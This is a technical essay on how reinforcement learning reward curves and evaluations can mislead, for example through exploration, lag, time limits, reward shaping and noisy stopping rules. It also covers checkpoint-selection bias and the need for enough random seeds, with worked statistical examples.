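Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms, can wrap the environment in a layer of code called Monitor, which adds up the rewards of each episode and reports the sum, or return, when the episode ends. The library logs the average of the latest 100 returns. Suppose a cart-pole episode lasts 180 steps and earns a return of 180. The logged average doesn't change until the episode ends, when 180 replaces the oldest of the 100 returns. If the oldest return was 30, the average rises by 150/100 = 1.5.

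The logged reward is therefore an average over the policies of the last 100 episodes, including their exploration, rather than a measure of any single policy. Algorithms such as DQN update the network during an episode, so even one return can come from many slightly different policies.

An evaluation return describes a single policy, because the practitioner freezes the network, runs separate test episodes and averages their returns. Stable-Baselines3's *Callbacks* describes a tool for this, EvalCallback, which by default runs five test episodes after every 10,000 training steps and always takes the policy's preferred action. With eight parallel environments the interval is 80,000 steps, because the tool counts a step in all eight as one. Users have to add EvalCallback themselves, and without it the library logs only the training average. MathWorks' *rlEvaluator* describes a similar option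 in MATLAB's reinforcement learning toolbox, which by default evaluates a greedy policy after every 100 training episodes.

Training and evaluation rewards can differ widely. A sample log in Stable-Baselines3's *Logger* shows −227 for training and −157 for evaluation in the same printout. The run had collected 77,824 steps in 19 rounds of 4,096 steps, and its episodes lasted 200 steps. The 100 episodes in the training average therefore covered 20,000 steps, or about five rounds, with a policy update after each. The log does not show how much of the 70-point gap comes from older policies, from exploration or from chance.

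### Exploration

Exploration usually lowers the logged reward. Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this with an agent that walks across a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The start and the goal are the two bottom corners, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping onto a cliff square gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode. The shortest path, along the edge of the cliff, has a return of −13, and a detour along the top row has a return of −17.

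Q-learning learns the edge path because its targets leave out exploration, while SARSA's targets include it and lead to the safer detour. With 10% random actions, an agent on the edge path has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step beside the cliff, and it falls in nearly a quarter of its attempts to cross. In the textbook's chart, Q-learning levels off at roughly −50 per episode and SARSA at roughly −25. SARSA's logged reward is therefore about 25 points higher, but Q-learning scores 4 points higher when both are evaluated without random actions.

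Lowering the exploration rate can also make the curve rise when the agent has learned nothing. If the agent's policy were fixed to the edge path and its share of random actions fell from 10% to zero, the logged reward would rise from about −50 to −13. Mnih and colleagues lowered this share from 100% to 10% over the first million frames of their Atari training, so a curve of their training returns would have reflected both learning and reduced exploration. They evaluated their agents with a constant 5% share of random actions.

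The remedy is to evaluate a frozen policy with a fixed amount of exploration, often none. The original Atari benchmark, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), did this by following 5,000 training episodes with 500 episodes in which the agent no longer learned. But an agent that must keep exploring in use really will fall off the cliff, so its logged reward is more relevant. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call the two measures online and offline returns, and warn that their curves can look alike although only the online return penalises excessive exploration. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommended reporting performance during training, arguing that an agent should keep improving as it gathers data.

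### Lag

Because the window contains older episodes, the logged reward lags behind the current policy's performance. If each episode's return is 1 point higher than the last, the average of the last 100 episodes is 49.5 points below the latest return. The lag also makes a sudden drop in performance look smaller at first. If a cart-pole agent drops from 500 steps per episode to 100, the log still shows 400 after 25 bad episodes.

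A user of RLlib, another popular library, posted an example on its forum under the title *What's different between episode_return_mean of each iteration and episode_reward?*. The user was training a DQN agent to control traffic lights. After four episodes the logged average was −152.93, although the fourth episode had a return of −9.71. After 20 episodes the average was −65.83. The last 17 episodes averaged about −42, so the first three were still lowering the logged average by about 24 points. The latest return would have been a bad guide too, since returns after the third episode ranged from about −5 to −127.

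The lag also grows as some agents improve, because their episodes get longer. In cart-pole, a window of 100 episodes covers 2,000 steps of training when each episode lasts 20 steps, and 50,000 when each lasts 500.

RLlib's default window also contains the latest 100 completed episodes. A reply in the forum thread *Constant episode_reward_mean over training, even setting horizon parameter* points out that the logged value stays the same if no episode ends during a round of data collection. A perfectly flat line may therefore mean that no new returns were logged. *Change the episode metrics as the timeframe is a bit vague?* notes that with large batches, more episodes may end in one round than the window can hold, so the average leaves some of them out.

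A shorter averaging window reduces the lag but increases the random error. Plotting every return behind the average, as the MathWorks training monitor does by default, at least makes sudden changes visible. Evaluating the current policy removes the lag.

### Episode length

An episode is logged only when it ends, so short episodes are logged first. Suppose half of a policy's episodes fail at step 10 with a return of 10, and the other half last 500 steps with a return of 500. The true mean is 255. Many libraries start several copies of the environment at once to collect data faster. If 100 copies start together, only failed episodes can finish during the first 499 steps, so the logged average is exactly 10. Around step 500 the long episodes begin to end and the average jumps, although the policy has not changed.

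This bias fades during training because each copy has at most one unfinished episode at any time, but it returns whenever an evaluation restarts all the copies. *Evaluation*, a documentation page for a library that trains agents on changing sets of tasks, warns against running parallel environments and saving the first 10 results. With the policy above and 10 copies, the first 10 results would all be failures about half the time, and the mean over many such evaluations would be below 100 instead of 255.

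The bias reverses when short episodes are the successes. In a maze where every step costs 1 point, half the episodes might reach the exit at step 10 and the other half wander until a limit of 500 steps. The true mean is −255, but from step 10 to step 499 the logged mean is −10, because only successful episodes have finished.

Assigning a number of episodes to each copy of the environment in advance removes the bias, because fast episodes then can't displace slow ones from the sample. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* does this. For 10 episodes on four copies, two copies run two episodes each and the other two run three each. The evaluation ends when every copy has finished its share.

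The choice of horizontal axis can also distort the learning curve. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode with one that happens to reach the goal after 100. On a chart that counts episodes, the first agent may appear to learn much faster, because it starts its second episode with about 100 times as much experience. They recommend counting steps instead, and giving each step the return of the episode it belongs to. Averaging such a curve weights each episode by its length, so the result is not comparable with an average over episodes. For the policy with returns of 10 and 500, the average over steps is about 490.

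Training logs and evaluations sometimes use different definitions of an episode. Machado and colleagues report that many Atari agents train on episodes that end when the player loses a life, while their evaluation episodes last for the whole game. If an agent scores 500 points with five lives, a log that treats each life as an episode shows about 100 per episode. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation* ignores the end-of-life signal and counts an episode only when Monitor reports the end of the game. Machado and colleagues recommend ending training episodes only when the game is over.

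### Time limits

Many environments cut off episodes that last too long. If every step has a negative reward, the cutoff raises the mean return by limiting how low the worst returns can go. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, nine out of ten episodes reach the goal in 100 steps, and the tenth never reaches it. The mean return is −110 with a limit of 200 steps, −140 with a limit of 500, and −1,090 with a limit of 10,000.

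Patterson and colleagues measured this effect in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They ran the same algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made the mean look better and hid much of the variation between runs. Shorter limits also make the task easier, because a stuck agent returns to the start. Patterson and colleagues suggest a limit that is large but still well below the total number of training steps.

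When each step earns points, the episode's step limit caps the return. With a 500-step limit and one point per step, a cart-pole policy that would drop the pole at step 501 scores the same 500 as one that could balance it indefinitely. Evaluating with a longer limit would distinguish the two policies. MathWorks says this is often useful, but its evaluator uses the training limit by default.

Time limits can also change what the agent learns. Many implementations treat the cut-off as a real ending, with no further reward possible. In the earlier task that gives 1 point per step forever, the correct value is 100, but an update at the time limit would use a target of 1. Because the agent cannot observe how much time is left, it gets contradictory targets for states that look the same.

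Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can produce a plateau. On simulated walking tasks, standard PPO often kept up at first with a version that could observe the remaining time, then levelled off below it. They explain that agents reach the time limit more often as they improve, so the contradictions become more frequent. An early plateau may therefore come from the time limit rather than the difficulty of the task.

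The right remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent should observe how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues gave this information to an agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and it learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode to gain extra distance. That is the right behavior when the episode ends there, but the robot would fall if it continued. If the limit is only a training convenience, the agent should bootstrap at the cut-off by adding the estimated value of the last state to the target. With this change and training episodes of only 200 steps, their agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

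Later work on simulated robots supports this treatment. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that bootstrapping at the cut-off raised total reward by about 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements, especially in two tasks where agents often reach the limit, and notes that researchers often fail to document this choice. Two curves for the same algorithm and task may therefore differ only because the code handles the last step differently.

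### Clipped, normalised and shaped rewards

Programmers often change the rewards to make training easier, and the log may then show the changed rewards. In their 2013 Atari experiments, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that one learning rate would suit all seven games. They evaluated the agents on the original game scores.

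A return made of clipped rewards counts scoring events and ignores their size. Suppose one policy collects twenty rewards of 10 points and another collects five rewards of 200. Their scores are 200 and 1,000, but their clipped returns are 20 and 5. If training moves from the first policy to the second, the clipped return falls by three quarters while the score rises fivefold. Mnih and colleagues noted that clipping could also hurt the agent's performance, because the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones.

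Normalising rewards changes the scale of the logged reward per episode. Machado and colleagues describe Atari agents that divide every reward by the size of the first nonzero reward they receive. If that reward is 10 points in one run and 50 in another, a score of 1,000 appears as 100 in the first log and 20 in the second. Other methods divide by a running measure of the size of recent returns, so a real doubling of the score can gradually disappear from the curve.

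Shaping adds rewards for intermediate progress, such as getting closer to a goal, so the logged reward can rise long before the agent completes the task. Even shaping that provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged can distort the log. The usual method gives each state a potential φ, which is zero once the episode has ended, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to −φ of the start state, whatever the agent does. Without discounting, their sum can vary with what the agent does. If φ is 10 in every state before the end and γ = 0.99, the last step adds −10 and every other step adds −0.1. The logged reward is then 10.9 points too low for a 10-step episode and 59.9 points too low for a 500-step episode.

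The remedy is to record the original rewards before any other code changes them. Stable-Baselines3's documentation therefore tells users to wrap the environment with Monitor before anything else. One of the library's standard functions for creating environments adds Monitor automatically, but an environment without it produces returns that include every later change. Monitor cannot separate out a bonus that the programmer wrote into the environment itself, so the environment has to report the unshaped score separately. (Original rewards can also misstate what the designer wanted, which a later section covers.)

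### Discounted training and undiscounted plots

The plotted return is undiscounted, so it can fall while the discounted return that the agent is trained to maximize rises. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can earn either 10 points on its first step or 20 points 100 steps later. The later reward has a discounted value of only 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3. If the agent switches to the 10 points, its discounted return rises from 7.3 to 10 and the plotted return drops from 20 to 10.

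Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting the undiscounted return when the discount factor is merely a setting of the algorithm. Machado and colleagues say that Atari agents generally achieve higher undiscounted scores when they train on discounted rewards, partly because discounting discourages them from putting off scoring. It is therefore not an error in itself to plot a different return from the one the agent is trained to maximize. Logging both returns helps diagnose a falling curve. If the discounted return rises while the undiscounted one falls, the agent may be too short-sighted for the task.

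In some tasks the undiscounted return is less informative than the discounted return. Patterson and colleagues use a maze with a single reward of 1 at the goal, where every completed episode has an undiscounted return of 1, however long it took. The discounted return is about 0.86 for a path of 15 steps and 0.13 for one of 200.

Discounting also explains a gap that may worry users of MATLAB's training monitor, which can plot the critic's estimate of the discounted return from the start of each episode next to the undiscounted return. In cart-pole, for example, even a perfect critic's estimate would appear far too low.

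### Settings of the evaluation

A policy trained with PPO normally samples its actions from a probability distribution, but both Stable-Baselines3 and MATLAB turn this randomness off during evaluation by default. The evaluation return then measures a different policy from the one that collected the training data. It is often higher than the training return because random actions cause mistakes, but some policies perform worse without the randomness.

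For example, suppose a robot can't tell two junctions apart. The exit is on the left at one junction and on the right at the other, and a wrong turn leads back to the same junction. Each turn costs 1 point, and the limit is 500 turns. A policy that turns left 51% of the time needs about two turns at either junction, for a mean return of about −2. Its deterministic version always turns left. If half the episodes start at each junction, it escapes on the first turn in half of them and never in the rest, so its mean return is −250.5. The best practice is to evaluate the policy in the form that will be deployed, or to report both numbers.

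When both the agent's actions and the environment are deterministic, every episode from the same start is identical, so five test episodes give no more information than one. Machado and colleagues point out that the original Atari environment was deterministic, so an agent could score highly by memorising a sequence of actions. Their remedy, "sticky actions", adds randomness to the environment.

By default, MATLAB's evaluator resets the random seed to the same value before each group of test episodes. This makes it easier to compare policies from different stages of training, because they encounter the same random events. But the curve can overstate the performance of an agent that happens to do well on those events, so a final evaluation should use new seeds.

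Users of the same tool can plot each group's highest return instead of its mean, but this overstates typical performance. In the 2013 Atari results, for example, DQN averaged 1,952 points on Q\*bert, while its best single episode reached 4,500.

### Curricula

A curriculum changes the task during training, usually from easy to hard. When the task gets harder, the logged reward can drop even though the agent has lost no skill. If the curriculum keeps matching the difficulty to the agent's ability, the reward curve may stay flat while the agent learns a great deal.

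An example program in the documentation of Ray, the project that includes RLlib, shows how a curriculum can keep the reward curve near the same level while the agent improves. After each round of training, the program selects task 1 if the logged reward is above 100, task 2 if it is above 200, and task 0 otherwise. If an agent averages 120 on task 0 and 60 on task 1, the program switches to task 1 once the logged reward passes 100, then switches back when it falls below 100. The curve hovers around 100, and it would still do so after the agent had improved to 150 on task 0 and 90 on task 1. The swings are wider because the logged reward is an average that still includes episodes from the previous task, which delays each switch.

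*Evaluation* states that training returns are not a good measure of performance under a curriculum. It recommends periodically testing the agent on tasks drawn uniformly from the whole range, preferably ones it has not trained on. It also advises resetting the environments before each test and using the same wrappers as in training, since a wrapper with a different time limit, for example, can change the result. In the Ray example, logging a separate average for each task would show the improvement that the combined curve hides.

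## Reward-based stopping rules and their error rates

Reward per episode is averaged over a limited number of episodes, so it contains random error even when nothing distorts it. A stopping rule repeatedly compares this average with a target during training and ends the run the first time the average reaches the target, even if that happens by chance. Common libraries average over few episodes by default, so a rule using these defaults can easily stop training while the policy's expected reward is still well below the target.

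### The rules in use

Most stopping rules are versions or combinations of these short procedures:

1. Fixed budget: train for a set number of steps or episodes, then stop.
2. Threshold: after each episode or evaluation, update the average return. Stop when it reaches the threshold.
3. No improvement: after each evaluation, compare the average with the best so far. If it is higher, record it and set a counter to zero. Otherwise add 1 to the counter, and stop when the counter exceeds N.
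4. Best checkpoint: after each evaluation, save the network if its average is the highest so far. When training ends for some other reason, return the saved network instead of the last one.

Noise cannot trigger a fixed budget, but a fixed budget also takes no account of whether the agent has learned the task.

Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.callbacks* contains all four. EvalCallback, its evaluation tool, records the highest average reward so far and can save the network that achieved it. The threshold rule uses this highest average, so a single lucky evaluation can end training. The no-improvement rule can also ignore early evaluations. The documentation's example sets N to 3 and ignores the first five evaluations, so training cannot end before the ninth.

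EvalCallback probably uses only five test episodes by default to limit computation. If each episode lasts 500 steps, five episodes add 2,500 steps to every 10,000 steps of training, and 100 episodes would add 50,000.

MathWorks' *rlMultiAgentTrainingOptions* offers several stopping criteria, including average reward, average episode length, total number of steps and the result of a separate evaluation. Another, "EpisodeReward", ends training as soon as a single episode reaches the target reward. For single agents, MathWorks' *rlTrainingOptions* by default limits each episode to 500 steps and stops training when the average length over 5 episodes reaches 500. These defaults suit cart-pole, where five full-length episodes in a row are a success. In a maze, the same five episodes would mean that the agent never found the exit, and training would stop before it had learned anything.

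Researchers often combine rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Composition of Quantum Circuit Optimisation Passes* (2026) stops training after more than five measurements without improvement on a validation set, or after 300,000 steps. All nine runs stopped before the step limit, typically after about 150,000 steps. The choice of rule also affects what an experiment can compare. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) uses both a fixed budget and a rule that requires k successes in the last n episodes. The success rule is useful for comparing how long each agent took, and the fixed budget for comparing how well each performs at the end.

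### "Solved" thresholds

Many test environments come with a registered reward threshold, and tutorials call a task "solved" when the average return passes it. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) introduced such thresholds in *OpenAI Gym*, for the library that later became Gymnasium. They wanted to measure learning speed by counting the episodes an agent needs before its average performance exceeds the threshold. They wrote that the threshold is chosen for each environment "in an ad-hoc way", for example as 90% of the best performance of a very heavily trained agent. The weaker that agent is, the lower the threshold. If the agent reached only 60% of the best possible return, the threshold would be 54% of the best possible return.

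Cart-pole's registered threshold is 475, and its maximum return is 500. The older version, with a 200-step limit, has a threshold of 195 and a maximum return of 200. The Gymnasium page that lists 475 states the threshold and the maximum return separately, but another copy of the page gives the thresholds as 500 and 200, which are the maximum returns. If a user copied 500 as the threshold, Stable-Baselines3 would stop only after five perfect test episodes in one evaluation, and a rule that requires the average to be greater than the threshold could never stop training.

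PyTorch-Ignite's *Reinforcement Learning with Ignite* uses a rule of that second form on the older cart-pole. After every episode it updates a running average:

new average = 0.05 × latest return + 0.95 × old average.

Training stops when the average exceeds 195. Because no return can exceed 200, this requires a long run of nearly perfect episodes. An agent with an average of 140 needs 49 perfect episodes in a row, and one episode of 100 steps lowers an average of 195 by almost 5 points. In the tutorial's sample log, the average was 160 at episode 800, 71 at episode 1,600 and 174 at episode 3,100, and it passed 195 at episode 3,289. With a threshold of 150, training would have ended by episode 800.

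The tutorial's code updates the network after every episode, including the last, so the average includes no episodes played by the final network. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) uses test episodes instead and stops training when the average reward over the last 10 passes the "solved" threshold.

### One stalled policy and twenty evaluations

Suppose a policy's returns have standard deviation σ across episodes. The average of n independent episodes then has a standard error of σ/√n, which is the typical size of its random error. A running average that gives the latest return a weight w has a standard error of σ√(w/(2 − w)). For w = 0.05, this is 0.16σ, about the same as for a plain average of 39 episodes.

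For example, suppose training has stalled at a policy with a true mean return of 180 and σ = 40, and the threshold is 200. If the averages follow a normal distribution, a single check passes with the following probability:

| Average | Example of its use | Standard error | Chance that one check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 episode | MathWorks, "EpisodeReward" | σ | 0.31 |
| 5 episodes | Default in Stable-Baselines3 and MathWorks | 0.45σ | 0.13 |
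| 10 episodes | *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* | 0.32σ | 0.06 |
| Running average, weight 0.05 | PyTorch-Ignite | 0.16σ | 0.0009 |
| 100 episodes | A larger test | 0.10σ | 0.0000003 |

Each evaluation has a 13% chance of a false pass, so the risk grows with repeated evaluations. The probability that at least one of 20 five-episode evaluations passes is 1 − 0.868²⁰, or 0.94. The best mean reward in the log would typically be about 213, even though the policy's true mean is 180. Those 20 evaluations use 100 episodes in total, and a single test on the average of all 100 would pass with a probability of about three in ten million.

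A sliding window creates even more opportunities for a false pass. Over 100 episodes, a five-episode window takes 96 positions, including the 20 separate groups of five, so the chance of a false pass is at least 94%. With the single-episode criterion, the chance of a false pass is already 84% after five episodes. PyTorch-Ignite's running average is much steadier, but the rule checks it after every episode. In this example, the stalled policy would pass after roughly 4,000 episodes on average, and it has about a one-in-five chance of passing within the first 1,000.

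The normal approximation can underestimate the chance of a false pass when a policy either succeeds or fails badly. Suppose a cart-pole policy scores 500 in 80% of episodes and 200 in the rest. Its mean is 440, below the threshold of 475. A five-episode evaluation reaches 475 only if all five episodes score 500, which happens 33% of the time. The normal approximation gives 26%. Over 20 such evaluations, the policy would almost certainly pass at least once. A single 100-episode evaluation would pass it less than 0.1% of the time.

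Averaging over too few episodes also causes missed stops. If the policy in the first example had a true mean of 210, a five-episode average would still fall below 200 in 29% of evaluations. A missed stop usually does less harm than a false pass because training continues until the next evaluation, although the policy may get worse in the meantime.

### Waiting for improvement

The no-improvement rule needs no threshold, which is useful when the maximum return is unknown. Stable-Baselines3's documentation presents it as a way to save time when the learning curves are "somehow well-behaved". The rule can stop an agent that is still learning if evaluations are noisy.

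In the documentation's example, training ends at the ninth evaluation if none of evaluations 6 to 9 sets a new record. If the policy has stalled, each of the nine evaluations is equally likely to be the highest, so training ends there with probability 5/9. If the true mean instead rises from 180 to 190 after the fifth evaluation, and σ = 40, the rule still ends training at the ninth evaluation about 33% of the time with five episodes per evaluation, and less than 1% of the time with 100.

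Some versions require a minimum improvement. In *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026), the counter resets only when the new average beats the old best by a set ratio, because reward signals are noisy. This prevents small chance gains from prolonging a stalled run, but it also makes the rule more likely to stop an agent that is improving slowly.

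*Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Option Hedging* (2025) adds a minimum performance requirement to its stopping rule. Training stops when the last five validation losses are all higher than the one before them and all six are lower than the loss of a baseline hedging strategy. If the policy has stalled, noise alone satisfies the first condition in one of every six windows of six losses. Only one of the algorithms tested ever triggered the rule.

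Other rules test directly whether the curve is flat. Dixit and ElSheikh (2022), in *Robust optimal well control using an adaptive multi-grid reinforcement learning framework*, train agents to control the flow of water through underground wells. They declare convergence when the return changes by less than a set percentage in each of the last n updates. They calculate every return on the same set of simulations, which keeps the noise low. With noisy evaluations, the rule would rarely stop training. In the stalled-policy example, two successive five-episode averages differ by less than 1% of the mean only about 6% of the time, so a long run of such small changes would be very unlikely.

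A small change per update also doesn't prove that little improvement remains. A return that grows by 0.5% per update stays within a 1% tolerance at every update, yet 100 more updates would raise it by 65%. The similar test for value iteration has a proven error bound, but it requires a known model.

*UniBYD* (2025), a framework for robotic manipulation, measures the slope of the average reward over three windows of different lengths. After at least 150 rounds, it stops training when all three slopes are below 0.0001. Using several windows makes a brief fluctuation less likely to end training. The paper's claim that this ensures the policy has fully exploited its potential is too strong, because a flat curve can have other causes. The rule sets only an upper limit on the slope, so a falling reward curve also satisfies it. Because the limit is an absolute number, dividing all rewards by 100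 would make the rule much easier to satisfy.

The review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) considers stopping criteria harder to define in reinforcement learning than in other machine learning. Performance can oscillate as the agent explores or as its policy or environment changes, so a stable sign of convergence may never appear.

### Giving up after early failures

Practitioners also stop runs that look hopeless. Kuang and Leung (2019), in *Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how often a simple rule of this kind gives up on something worthwhile. Their learner tries out an option, such as a new route to work, and abandons it as soon as the failures are at least as numerous as the successes. Suppose the complete series of trials would contain x failures and kx successes in random order, with k above 1. The learner then gives up before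 the end with probability

2/(k + 1).

The proof compares two kinds of series in which the learner gives up. The first kind starts with a failure, which happens with probability 1/(k + 1), and the learner gives up at once. The second kind starts with a success, and the learner gives up when the number of failures later equals the number of successes. Swapping successes and failures up to the first tie turns each series of the second kind into one of the first. The swap also works in reverse, because a series that starts with a failure must reach a tie before the successes can outnumber the failures. There are therefore equally many series of each kind, and the total probability of giving up is 2/(k + 1).

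An option that succeeds four times as often as it fails is thus abandoned 40% of the time, and one that succeeds nine times as often as it fails is still abandoned 20% of the time. Kuang and Leung's simulations agree closely with the formula, which also holds for an endless series of independent trials that each succeed with probability k/(k + 1).

Kuang and Leung propose forgiving an initial failure, which they calculate lowers the error from 40% to 38% when there are 60 successes and 15 failures. A longer minimum trial period helps much more. If independent trials succeed 80% of the time and the learner cannot give up before the tenth trial, the error falls from 40% to about 4%.

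The model is too simple to supply an error rate for deep reinforcement learning. It counts rewards but ignores their size, and it mixes successes and failures at random, so the learner never improves. A real agent usually fails most at the beginning, which makes early failures even less informative. In a task with rare rewards, the agent may fail in thousands of episodes before its first success, and the rule would end training at the first failure. (The next section covers runs that improve after a long flat stretch.)

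### The best checkpoint and its score

Keeping the best checkpoint protects against a late fall in performance, but the score used to select it is usually higher than its true mean return. In the example of the stalled policy, all 20 evaluations have a true mean of 180, and the highest of them averages 213. Reporting that score for the saved network therefore overstates its return by 33 points on average.

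Patterson and colleagues describe the same effect, maximization bias, in the choice of an algorithm's settings. When averages are noisy, the expected value of the highest average is at least as high as the highest true mean. A common remedy they describe is to choose the settings using one set of results and estimate their performance using another. The new estimate is unbiased for the chosen settings, although other settings may be better.

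This bias can change the outcome of a comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined two algorithms, CURL and DER, on a benchmark of 26 Atari games with little training data. CURL appeared to be better when its published results, which involved taking a maximum, were compared with DER's, which used performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER with CURL's procedure, DER scored far above CURL's reported results.

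The effect can be modest in other settings. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) notes that most papers on reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards for language models do not specify how they chose a checkpoint, so it compares its own results under different selection rules. Choosing peak checkpoints instead of stopping every run at the same budget raised the average score by 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 points for the paper's own methods. The main conclusions stayed the same, but several differences of less than a point changed direction.

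A checkpoint with an inflated score can still be a good choice. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 random seeds each. They estimated the true return of every policy from 500 separate episodes, then compared three ways to choose one:

- the last policy;
- the policy with the highest average over the latest 50 training episodes;
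- the policy with the highest average over five test episodes, with testing limited to about 20% of the cost of training.

Choosing a policy by test episodes beat each of the other methods in about 66% of comparisons and tied in about 8%. It beat keeping the last policy every time that policy had fallen far below the best one. The advantage was smaller when performance hardly fell, as on a simulated lunar lander, where the last policy was already accurate enough. Choosing by training returns often gave the same result as keeping the last policy, partly because those returns lag behind and mix several policies.

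Five episodes ranked the policies fairly well because policies within a run often differed by more than the noise. The ranking from five episodes correlated with the ranking from 500 at between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the task. With 100 episodes, the correlation was at least 0.97. But these correlations cover the whole run, including the poor policies at the start, so they are weaker evidence of how well five episodes can rank the few best policies.

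Echevarrieta and colleagues also started every evaluation in a run from the same initial states, which makes checkpoints easier to compare, whereas Stable-Baselines3 draws new initial states each time by default. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend test-based selection with a cost limit. However, they chose the number of test episodes and the cost limit that gave the highest average accuracy on the same tasks they used to evaluate the method, and they tested only PPO, so the advantage may be smaller on other tasks or with other algorithms.

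The average return may also be the wrong basis for choosing a policy. *For SALE* (2023) judges a policy by its lowest return over a few assessment episodes, which favours consistent policies. The assessment can end early if one return falls below the saved checkpoint's minimum. The cart-pole policy that fails in 20% of episodes would have a minimum of 200 in about two thirds of five-episode assessments, even though its average is often high.

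### Tests with controlled error rates

The simplest remedy for false passes is to freeze the network whenever a five-episode evaluation reaches the threshold, run 100 new episodes and judge the network by those alone. The stalled policy with a mean of 180 would trigger this confirmation test after 13% of evaluations but almost never pass it, and the tests would add about 13 episodes per evaluation on average.

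A policy just below the threshold is harder to reject. With a true mean of 195, it passes a 100-episode test 11% of the time, and each new confirmation test gives it another chance to pass. To keep the total probability of a false pass within, say, 5%, the practitioner can allow the kth test a false-pass probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run. The chance of at least one false pass cannot exceed their sum, even if the network changes between tests.

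The drawback is a higher pass mark. With σ = 40 and 100 episodes per test, the first test requires an average reward of 207.8 and the twentieth requires 214.7. If σ has to be estimated from the test episodes, the marks must be higher still. With five episodes, the first test would require the average to exceed the threshold by 2.78 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96.

A sequential test can save episodes by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose a practitioner wants to tell a frozen policy with a mean of 180 from one with a mean of 220, with an error rate of about 1% either way. The sequential probability ratio test, a standard statistical method, works as follows when returns are roughly normal with σ = 40:

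1. Start a total at zero.
2. After each test episode, add the return minus 200.
3. Pass the policy if the total reaches 184, and reject it if the total falls to −184.

This takes about 10 episodes on average if the true mean is 180 or 220, whereas a fixed-length test needs 22. The boundaries already account for checking after every episode. The network must stay frozen throughout, so the test cannot use returns from ordinary training.

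If the practitioner also reports a final score, it should come from episodes that were not used for stopping or selection. Recent experiments with language models follow this practice. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) chooses the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and reserves two versions of a separate benchmark for the final results. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compares checkpoints on a development set and fixes its choice before using the final test set. The experiments on option hedging also keep selection separate from final testing.

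### Variation between random seeds

More test episodes give a more accurate score for one trained network, but they do not show how another training run would turn out. The random seed determines the initial weights, the exploration and other random choices in a run, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different policies.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, demonstrated this with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, on a simulated running robot. They trained it ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like results from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. That value is probably too small, because the test covered the entire training curve, whose points are not independent. Still, the experiment shows that an average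 of five runs can mislead. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Variation depends on the task and the algorithm. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, PPO's mean return on the running robot was 3,043, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,920 to 4,165. TRPO's mean return on a one-legged hopping robot was 2,965, with an interval from 2,854 to 3,076.

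Seeds and test episodes reduce different parts of the error. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true mean return between seeds. With m seeds and n test episodes per seed, the standard error of the overall average is

√(τ²/m + σ²/(mn)).

If τ = 30 and σ = 40, five seeds with five episodes each give a standard error of 15.6. Running 100 episodes per seed lowers it only to 13.5, while using twenty seeds with five episodes each lowers it to 7.8. Adding seeds helps more in this case, but each one requires another complete training run.

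The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote. For n seeds, it gives the usual confidence interval, the mean plus or minus t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the final scores and t depends on n. The margin is 1.24s for five seeds and 0.47s for 20. The textbook adds that bootstrap intervals may be more reliable because scores are often skewed. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed runs with replacement and measures how much the average varies.

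A confidence interval computed from very few runs can also understate the uncertainty. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The margin of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. On the hardest tasks, the margin was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn a useful policy.

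Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in their benchmark, while most earlier papers on it had used three or five runs. They found that about 50 to 100 runs were needed to estimate the median score across games with little uncertainty. As an alternative that needs fewer runs, they recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, together with bootstrap intervals. This is useful for comparing algorithms, but for someone who plans to train only once, the discarded low scores matter too, because they show how badly a run can go.

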